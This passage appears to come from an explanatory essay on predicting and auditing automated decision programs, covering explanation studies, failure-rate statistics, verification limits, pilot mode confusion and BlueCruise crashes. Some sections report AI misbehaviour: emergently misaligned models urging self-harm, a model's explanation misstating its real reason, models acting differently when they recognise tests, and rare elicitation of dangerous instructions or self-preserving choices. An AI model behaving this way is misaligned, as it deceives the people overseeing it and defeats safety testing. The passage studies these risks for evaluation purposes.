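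In a second task, participants had to flip the network's decision by changing one property of a wine or mushroom. This is harder than ordinary counterfactual simulation, where the experimenter chooses the change. On wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. Ordinary users might do worse on both tasks, because the researchers had excluded another 300 people, almost half of those screened, for failing questions about the interface and the explanations.

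Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers help people predict what the models will answer. Their 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a changed version, first without its explanation and then with it. One kind of change turned a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car into one about a sports car.

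The volunteers' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A gain of 2 points on 700 questions could be chance, and practice may account for some of it. According to the paper's abstract, explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and language models, but the human results don't support a claim that strong. The rise in confidence is a concern for anyone planning to use such explanations as a safeguard, because an operator who feels sure of a wrong prediction has less reason to check it.

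The volunteers' notes show that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question, and misled when they included a plausible detail that had no bearing on the new answer. One volunteer inferred from a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs that the model would judge police officers' work dangerous.

### Language models as substitutes for participants

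Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers have language models make the predictions instead. The models often seem to benefit more from explanations than people do. In Hong and Roth's main experiment, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

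The best evidence that models' explanations of their own decisions are informative comes from Mayne and colleagues, who also used models as predictors. They had 18 models make yes/no judgements about 7,000 pairs of cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to the second case in a pair, with and without its explanation for the first. The explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanation also helped slightly more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that the benefit did not come only from reading a sensible argument.

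Some explanations made predictions worse. For between about 6% and 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted the opposite. (Whether written reasoning is reliable evidence after an accident is a separate matter, because a model may then have more reason to misreport it.)

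Poché and colleagues found that a language model can score well on these tests without any explanation. The model predicted how a text classifier would label passages, for instance whether a biography described a dentist or a surgeon. They balanced the test so that the classifier was right on half the passages, which meant that a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% when they were given only the task and the names of the labels, with no examples of the classifier's decisions. A score of 70% requires correctly predicting at least 40% of the classifier's errors. This was probably possible because passages that mislead one language model often mislead another. Adding explanations usually changed the predictions little, though it helped more when the labels were easy to confuse.

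Replacing the labels with neutral names such as "Class_1" creates another loophole, because an explanation can help the predictor just by revealing which real label each name stands for. Poché and colleagues built a sham explanation that did only this, and it beat every genuine concept-based explanation they tested. They recommend including such a sham in any test with hidden labels, and repeating the test with several predictor models. They do not claim to have proved that the models ignored the explanations, but a gain measured with model predictors is still only a reason to run the test on people and cannot replace it.

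### How well specialists forecast

Specialists know far more about these programs than the participants in most experiments, but they too can miss important behaviour. In 2025, researchers reported that training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They called this effect emergent misalignment and found it in GPT-4o and other models. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, the retrained models encouraged users to harm themselves and stated that AI should enslave humans.

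The original team surveyed other researchers before publishing. Team member Owain Evans told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the team had asked people to predict the result without revealing that they already had a surprising one. The respondents did not expect it. Evans also knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation. The follow-up study cites the survey as evidence of an alarming gap in the understanding of these models.

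The survey is good evidence that the result was hard to foresee, but it cannot show how often specialists are wrong. Evans described it as a little survey, and it was about an experiment whose result had already surprised the people who ran it. Specialists might predict most experiments correctly and still get one like this wrong.

A fairer test would collect forecasts for a series of experiments before anyone runs them. Suppose researchers state probabilities for 40 possible results. If their forecasts are well calibrated, the results they give a 5% chance should occur about one time in twenty. A common way to score each forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a result that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. If a result occurred, a researcher who gave it a 5% chance would score 0.95², or about 0.90, while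 one who gave it a 50% chance would score 0.25. A single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes see a 5% event happen, but the average over 40 forecasts is informative.

The forecast question also has to describe the experiment in detail. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few examples of good behaviour appeared to realign the retrained models almost at once, but this was largely an effect of the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. They could hardly have scored a specialist's answer to a general question about whether good examples would realign such a model.

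Specialists can also try to look inside a program. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that put a language model's internal activity into words, either by answering questions about it, describing it freely, or listing the features it contains. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would alter the first model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same when models from two other companies made the predictions.

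The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had deliberately trained a hidden behaviour into a model. When the behaviour arose naturally, the tools usually detected both it and the part of the prompt that the edit targeted, but their output almost never included a statement that one caused the other. The output of the tool that gives free-form descriptions explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. A human specialist might infer more from the same output. Until someone shows this, access to a model's internals is weak evidence that an auditor can predict what the model will do.

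### Whether prediction amounts to understanding

Critics of these tests object that a person can predict single decisions without understanding the program. Baer and colleagues' results support the objection. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 of 20 graphs correctly with a perfect heatmap, only 12 named the right rule, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have known the rule and struggled to put it into words, but others may have learned to match shapes to classes without knowing why the match worked.

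Baer and colleagues reply that prediction is a minimal requirement, because an explanation that does not enable people to predict decisions in a simple, controlled task is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. This is a good reason to take failures to predict seriously, provided the program was predictable enough for someone to succeed, but it gives much less support to conclusions drawn from successful predictions. Asking people to state the rule is not enough either. In the 85% group, 17 people named it correctly, but only 8 of them reached 16 correct predictions.

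A better test uses inputs on which the right rule and a plausible wrong rule lead to different decisions. The braking car from earlier brakes at 26.25 m when travelling at 15 m/s. Someone who believes that it always brakes at about 26 m will predict nearly every decision correctly if every trial takes place at that speed. At 10 m/s, the threshold falls to 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 m. With an obstacle 20 m ahead, that person will wrongly predict braking, which reveals a misunderstanding that many trials at 15 m/s could miss.

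## What tests and proofs can establish before an accident

People who cannot predict a program's individual decisions can still run it many times and count its failures, or try to prove that it never makes a particular mistake. Both methods can settle modest claims about simple programs, but neither can support the much stronger claims that makers of cars, aircraft and language models would like to make. For testing, it is easy to calculate roughly how strong a claim the results can support.

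### What a run without failures shows

Suppose an auditor drives the braking car at obstacles 300 times and it brakes in time on every run. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If the car fails with probability p on each run, and one run has no effect on the next, the chance of n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, the auditor sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

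p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on the car's failure rate is 1%. This means that a car with a higher failure rate would complete 300 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test.

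One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would then need about 470 runs to claim the same 1%. The auditor also has to count every run, because driving until 300 runs in a row pass without a failure, and reporting only those 300, does not establish the bound.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to cover

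−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. That is the cheapest possible case, because it assumes a perfect record. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than human drivers, a fleet would need about 5 billion miles before its results could be expected to show that they were safer at all.

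Driverless fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo, which runs taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance in the calculation, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. The calculation applies only if nobody died, and Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The human rate of 1.09 also includes motorcycles, lorries and motorways, while Waymo compares its cars with passenger vehicles on city streets.

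The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 such crashes per million miles, compared with a rate of 0.21 for human drivers. Extending this result to deaths alone assumes that deaths fall in proportion to serious injuries. That is plausible, but a program could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare, very severe kind that human drivers don't.

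These are the company's own figures, though they draw on crash reports it must file with the federal regulator. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the cars did worse than people in one of the four cities, Austin, a difference that a single combined rate would have hidden.

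### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft makers face stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the usual requirement for life-critical systems as a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. By the 3/n bound, demonstrating this through testing at 95% confidence would take between 30 million and 3 billion missions without a failure.

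| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free operation needed | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the human rate | 3.9 million miles | About 65 days with 100 cars |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate | 275 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 cars |
| At most one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 34 years with 10,000 copies, or 340,000 years with one |

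Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli argue that the mistakes are in the program from the start, but the inputs that expose them arrive from outside at unpredictable times, so the failures look random to an observer.

Engineers have tried to avoid long test times by fixing each fault as it appears, plotting how quickly the failure rate falls, and extending the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive versions. According to the fitted line, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. The last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear, because the faults that remain near the end are the ones that almost never cause a failure.

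Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

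Testing also cannot easily show that a given set of versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would calculate a failure rate over 300 times too low.

Testing can be practical for programs that decide rarely and run quickly. If a program makes one decision a day, and each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 1.3 years of testing for a target that would take over a million years at ten decisions per second. They warn that slow systems usually take longer over each decision, and that a person or program must also check each answer. Still, an auditor should always ask how many decisions per hour the requirement covers, since that number can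 determine whether the test is feasible.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that people can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Practitioners can usefully respond by requiring less reliability from the program and more from the design around it. Suppose the braking program must fail less than once in 10,000 hours. Testers could show that with a hundred cars in under two weeks of continuous driving. A separate, simpler device must then catch nearly all of the remaining failures, and the auditor can test it by provoking failures on purpose. If it catches 3,000 out of 3,000, it misses at most about one in a thousand. Multiplying the two rates gives one uncaught failure in 10 million hours, provided that the provoked failures resemble the real ones.

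Engineers also seldom start from the complete ignorance that the 3/n bound in effect assumes. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes reworking Kalra and Paddock's question to ask how much driving adds to developers' existing confidence. Suppose a new car is either very good, with 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 2. After 100 million miles without a death, someone who had put the chance of "bad" at 10% should lower it to 1.6%, but someone who had put it at 50% should lower it only to 13%. An auditor should therefore examine the grounds for the starting figure at least as closely as the mileage. The contributor adds that strong claims remain hard to prove either way.

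### When the tests stop applying

The bound holds only if the trials were a fair sample of the conditions of use and the program has not changed since. A thousand clean runs on dry roads do not show how the program will perform on wet ones. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are similarly cautious about Waymo, whose cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. This restriction limits what anyone can conclude about other roads, but it is sensible because a maker that keeps to conditions it has tested can make claims that its evidence supports, and then extend the operating domain as evidence from new conditions comes in.

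Software updates add a further difficulty because, on a strict reading, miles driven by earlier versions don't count as evidence about the new one. Waymo covered roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. If it had replaced the software at the start of that quarter and no deaths had followed, the upper bound on the new version's death rate would still be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. This approach discards too much evidence when an update changes little. But it is hard to say how much of the old evidence still counts, because a small edit can have large effects, and retraining a learned program may change its behaviour on inputs that nobody meant to affect.

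Makers usually respond by releasing updates in stages, first to a few users and then to more. If a stage of n trips has no failures, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. The next stage could then plausibly have up to 6 failures if it has twice as many trips, or up to 30 if it has ten times as many. A maker that could not accept 6 failures needs some other reason to expect fewer before doubling the number of trips.

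A program that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each, so its test results may not predict what it will do in use. Until 2015, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test and turned up the pollution controls until the test ended. A language model may have learned to act differently in tests without anyone programming it to, because test prompts often have recognisable features, such as an invented company and an implausibly easy chance to misbehave.

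If a model recognises 90% of an auditor's prompts as tests and always behaves well on those, only 300 of 3,000 trials without a failure are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. The auditor rarely knows what share the model recognised. Drawing the test prompts from records of real use makes them harder to recognise as tests. Continuing to count failures after release avoids the problem, but some failures will then be found only in real use.

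### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A maker may test a language model on a thousand prompts and then release it to answer billions, so the test can miss rare behaviours even if the sample is fair and the program doesn't change. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to learn more from the test prompts.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on the randomness in a model's output. A prompt that the model usually refuses might produce dangerous instructions once in ten thousand attempts. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and it can reveal a risk that a single answer would miss. The probability is much higher for some prompts than for others, and they found that the highest probabilities in a sample of prompts rise in a regular way as the sample grows.

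Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in prompts. On their scaling law, it goes on shrinking by a third each time:

| One prompt in | Has an elicitation probability of at least |
| --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% |
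| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% |

The maker can use a thousand prompts that probably all drew refusals to forecast that the worst of 100,000 will succeed about once in 60 attempts. Jones and colleagues take logarithms twice, fit a straight line to the ten highest results, and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other record events, gives reasons to expect such a line for many kinds of data, but not all.

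The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and some of the misses were large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model, and in a safety test it is worse to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

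Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little computation, rather than the probability of harmful instructions in general. The forecasts remained accurate in a smaller experiment with 10,000 prompts, in which the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale word such as "bleach". The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer under different developer instructions. They tested this only on made-up multiple-choice questions, so the results may be a poor guide to what a model does over a long task.

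The overall risk depends on every prompt, not just the worst one. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, no single prompt looks dangerous, but the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this overall risk, by combining the measured probabilities with the extrapolated ones.

The method needs good estimates of very small probabilities, and sampling a prompt thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the compute needed by using importance sampling. The researchers steer a copy of the model towards the harmful behaviour, so that it appears often, and then correct for how much the steering raised its probability.

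More efficient estimates still rest on the main assumption that prompts after release come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study prompts that change over time, and people who want to misuse a model will change theirs when the first ones fail. They also checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many prompts as in the test. They expect the line to continue to billions of prompts, but nobody has verified that. A cautious maker would extend the line by a factor of about ten at a time, release the model to that many users, and fit the line again on the prompts that arrive. Jones and colleagues suggest something similar, using the highest observed probability as a running warning during deployment.

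### What no general method can prove

A proof can cover every input, including those nobody would have thought to test. But no tool can determine, for every program, whether it is safe. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this is impossible even for the much simpler question of whether a program will ever stop.

Suppose someone had written a checker that could always correctly determine whether a program will eventually stop on a given input. A programmer could then write a program C that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to test whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. C runs forever if the result is yes and stops if it is no. If the programmer runs C on its own text, C does the opposite of the checker's result. The checker is therefore wrong about C, so no checker can solve this problem, called the halting problem, for every program and input.

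Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every question about what programs do, rather than how their code is written, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Suppose, for example, that a checker could always determine whether a driving program ever commands full acceleration. To find out whether another program, P, stops, an engineer could write a driving program that first runs P with its outputs disconnected and then commands full acceleration. The driving program would command full acceleration only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

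These theorems rule out a single method that gives a correct yes or no for every program. They don't rule out a proof about one particular program, or a checker that may return "don't know", so they don't show that complex software is impossible to verify, as people sometimes suggest. They also don't apply to programs with a fixed amount of memory, since such a program has only finitely many states and must eventually stop or repeat one. Most learned models that map a camera image to an output perform a fixed number of steps, so they always stop.

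For real programs, size is the more serious obstacle. A program with one 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and at a million tests per second an auditor could try them all in 72 minutes. With two such inputs, it would take 585,000 years. With ten, there are 2³²⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. A billion computers, each testing a billion combinations per second, would need more than 10⁶⁰ times the age of the universe. And this counts only single decisions, not sequences in which earlier inputs affect later ones. (A question asked after an accident is far cheaper to settle, because it concerns one recorded run and a few changes to it.)

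Proof avoids the counting by covering whole ranges of inputs at once. Suppose the car brakes whenever the sensor reads less than the stopping distance plus 3 m. Assume that the sensor always overstates distance by less than 3 m, if at all, that readings arrive continuously, and that the brakes deliver 6 m/s² after half a second. Then, at any speed, by the time the true distance to a stationary obstacle has shrunk to the stopping distance, the reading is below the threshold, so the program has already commanded braking and the car stops in time.

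It also shows that proofs about real systems usually fail because their assumptions are false. The sensor described earlier has errors with a standard deviation of 2 m, so about 7% of its readings overstate the distance by more than 3 m. The car would still hit things even though the proof's logic was correct. An auditor should read a proof's assumptions first and ask who measured each one, because they are claims about the world that only tests can support.

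It can be hard even to write down what to prove about a learned program. Engineers can define "brakes before an obstacle 25 m ahead" exactly, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A practical solution is to let the learned program choose the route and speed, add a small, separately written braking rule that can overrule it, and verify only that rule. Engineers can prove that the rule does what they intend whatever the learned program does, and use statistics to assess the sensor that supplies the rule's input.

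Simplifying the design can also make testing much easier. If a decision depends only on whether each of ten 32-bit inputs is above or below some limit, the designer can convert them to ten yes/no signals before they reach the decision logic. That logic then has 1,024 possible inputs instead of 2³²⁰, so a tester can try every one.

### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Tests are most informative about the conditions in which they took place. Bellot and colleagues prove theorems about whether an observer can use what a program did in one setting to predict what it will do in another. The observer in these theorems watches a competent program but cannot see its internal model of the world.

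A program's decision is weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one option, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With two options, these are the same. With three, an observer might know that a program will never choose C without knowing whether it will choose A or B. That can be enough for safety if C is the dangerous option.

In the medical example, where a second drug holds the new patients' blood pressure at one value, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Among the earlier patients, 40% had that blood pressure without the second drug. A succeeded in all of them and B in half. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure, so each treatment might succeed in all of them or in none. The expected success rate in the new setting is therefore between 40% and 100% for A, and between 20% and 80% for B. The program's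 estimate could favour A by as much as 80 percentage points or B by as much as 40.

A different mix of earlier patients could narrow these ranges. If 80% of the earlier patients had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, A would succeed in at least 80% of patients and B in at most 60%, so the observer could be sure that the program would choose A. In this example, the observer could be sure of this whenever more than two thirds of the earlier patients had that blood pressure.

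Another of the theorems shows that observers who know only that patients' blood pressure will differ in some way cannot rule out any decision, however much behaviour they have seen. Knowing how common each blood pressure is among the new patients helps, but often not enough. In the example, both choices remain possible even if observers learn that 90% of the new patients have the relevant value. The ranges widen further if the program may have learned the old setting only approximately, or may pursue a goal slightly different from the one its makers measure. Observers can conclude nothing if the two goals might be entirely unrelated.

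The theorems allow for every internal model that fits the data, including strange ones that training might never produce, so they do not prove that agents are unpredictable in practice. Someone who knows more about how blood pressure affects the disease can exclude many of these models. The result does rule out the common argument that a program must be safe in a new setting because it has behaved well for a long time in an old one. Watching it for longer in the old setting adds nothing, but observing it in further settings can tighten the bounds and cannot loosen them. A hospital would therefore let the program make recommendations for some patients on the second drug, with a doctor making the actual decision, before relying on it for the rest.

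### Whether complex systems must fail

These limits all concern a program tested or analysed as a unit. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people test the parts and run the whole. These systems are interactively complex, so failures in different places can combine in ways nobody planned for or can quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are inherent in the design, not that they are frequent.

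Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where several small faults combined and the operators misread what was happening. His argument is plausible because a system with 100 components has 4,950 pairs that might interact badly and 161,700 groups of three, and no team examines them all. He also pointed out that safety devices add components and therefore interactions. For example, the braking car discussed earlier braked too late because, as a precaution, it waited for a second reading.

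Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that ran hazardous, complicated systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that people in these organisations train constantly, treat small errors as warnings, and let whoever knows most about a problem take charge, regardless of rank. On this view, a well-run organisation can keep accidents very rare even when the technology leaves little room for error.

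The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American record with nuclear weapons. He found so many close calls that his conclusion was closer to Perrow's view, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war seems to favour the optimists. The absence of a rare event is weak evidence of safety. By the 3/n bound, forty years without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate of about one every 13 years.

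Leveson, who later developed STPA, and three colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that Perrow is too pessimistic, that the Berkeley researchers are too optimistic, and that the debate confuses reliability with safety. A part can do exactly what its specification requires and still help cause an accident, so making every part more reliable does not make the whole safe. In their approach, safety depends on how the parts constrain one another, and engineers can design those constraints, so complexity and coupling are partly design choices.

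This seems the most useful of the three positions for someone building or auditing a decision program, though it doesn't refute Perrow. His theory is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and it is easy to call a system too complex once it has failed. The Three Mile Island accident was also more foreseeable than he suggested, since a similar valve had stuck open at another American plant in 1977 and operators there had made a similar mistake. Airliners became about five times safer between the 1980s and the mid-2010s while their automation grew more complicated, so added complexity does not always make a system less safe. But Perrow claimed only that accidents of this type will never stop altogether, and the 737 MAX crashes, in which one faulty reading set off several alarms and an unfamiliar program at once, fit his description well.

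Loosening the coupling usually has a drawback. In the braking car, a driver who notices that the program has not braked at 26.25 m has half a second to react. If the program normally braked at 41.25 m, the driver would have a second and a half, which is still not long for someone who was not expecting to act. The car would also brake more often for things that turn out not to be in its way, with other vehicles close behind.

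## Anticipating the program while supervising it

A driver who has a second and a half to notice that a program has not braked can use that time only if they already expect it to brake. An operator therefore has to keep predicting what the program will do while it runs. At each moment they need to know its mode, what it has detected, what it will do next, and when it will be unable to handle the situation. The driver of the braking car needs to know that the program is on, that it has detected the obstacle, that it will brake at 26.25 m, and that this will be too late on a wet road.

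### Pilots and the modes of their aircraft

Mode confusion often leads to an automation surprise, in which the program does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something they expected. Operators who know which mode the program is in can also be surprised if they misunderstand how that mode works.

According to AeroSafety World (2008), the airline accident most often cited for mode confusion is the April 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan. During the approach, the first officer accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The crew pushed the nose down to continue the descent while the autopilot trimmed it up. The aircraft eventually climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

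Less dramatic misunderstandings were common among airline pilots of that period. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots to describe times when the plane's flight management system, which can fly a whole programmed route, had surprised them. They got 135 replies, and 28 reports concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded. If a pilot sets too steep a climb, for example, the system switches to another mode to protect the airspeed, and the rate of climb can change sharply.

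One crew levelled off at 29,000 feet on instructions from air traffic control, but left the planned cruise altitude in the computer at 31,000 feet. They predicted the start of the descent using their actual altitude, but the computer was still using 31,000 feet, so the aircraft flew past the point where they expected it to descend. It slowed from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. When they started the descent themselves, the computer used a rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path.

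Pilots with a story to tell were probably more likely to reply, so the survey cannot show how often such surprises happen. Sarter and Woods therefore also ran an experiment in which 20 pilots each flew a simulator for about an hour. Fourteen were experienced on the aircraft and six were finishing their training. The researchers included situations that the earlier reports had shown to be difficult, and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods without stopping the flight.

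Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The group did much worse when they had to predict what the system would do or get it out of a mode.

| Task | Result among 20 pilots |
| --- | --- |
| Describe how to abort a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 16 left out disconnecting it |
| Predict two mode indications during take-off | 5 predicted both, 12 one, 3 neither |
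| Give the altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew it |
| Explain how to leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the landing signals | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

The omission in the first row matters because, below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back. Some pilots argued afterwards that they could have held the levers. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would think of holding them.

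The researchers also made the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway fail during the approach. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display where the indications had disappeared. Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering new targets, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed greatly on only three tasks, so ordinary flying had not closed many of the gaps.

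### What monitoring does to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained ten years earlier why such problems might be hard to remove. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, mainly watching the program and taking over when it fails. But even a motivated person cannot keep effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

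Taking over is also difficult, because operators who seldom control a process by hand lose the skill and lack the detailed sense of its current state that comes from controlling it. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened and the task needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the most investment in training its operators.

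Successful automation also encourages over-reliance, which means using a program without properly monitoring it, or in conditions it was not built for. An over-reliant operator may know that the program can fail. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers have covered a billion miles hands-free with the system in five years. On nearly all of those miles, a driver who looked away for a few seconds would probably have come to no harm, and people learn from that experience to monitor the system less closely.

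### The BlueCruise crashes of 2024

Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls the car's speed while the driver watches the road, and on certain mapped highways the driver may let go of the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two nighttime crashes in which Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

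On 24 February 2024 in San Antonio, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph struck a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds, but the Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. During the last five seconds he kept looking back at the screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. He looked at the road for a total of at most 0.4 seconds according to one part of the report, and about a second according to another.

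Mode confusion doesn't seem to explain this crash. The driver had owned the car since it was new and had driven it more than 11,000 miles. Twice earlier in the trip, BlueCruise had switched out of hands-free mode and prompted him to hold the wheel, and he did so within two seconds each time.

On 3 March, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia hit a Hyundai stopped behind a disabled Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal standard for presuming impairment. She was facing forwards, but an image taken by the car's camera two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. She told police she had been driving no faster than 64 mph.

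Ford had designed the car's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. At long range the software can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking for it would endanger the traffic behind. The choice is defensible, but the owner's manual does not mention it, so even a driver who had read the manual could not have predicted it. Emergency braking is a separate system that acts only when its confidence in a detected hazard reaches 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia it registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before the impact, with a confidence of 0. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to react in these conditions.

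The driver-monitoring camera did little to help. It triggers an alert after the driver looks away for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer. A driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2, keeping their eyes off the road 96% of the time without ever triggering an alert. In San Antonio, the system recorded the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds. It did the same in Philadelphia, with high confidence, because it could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of the road.

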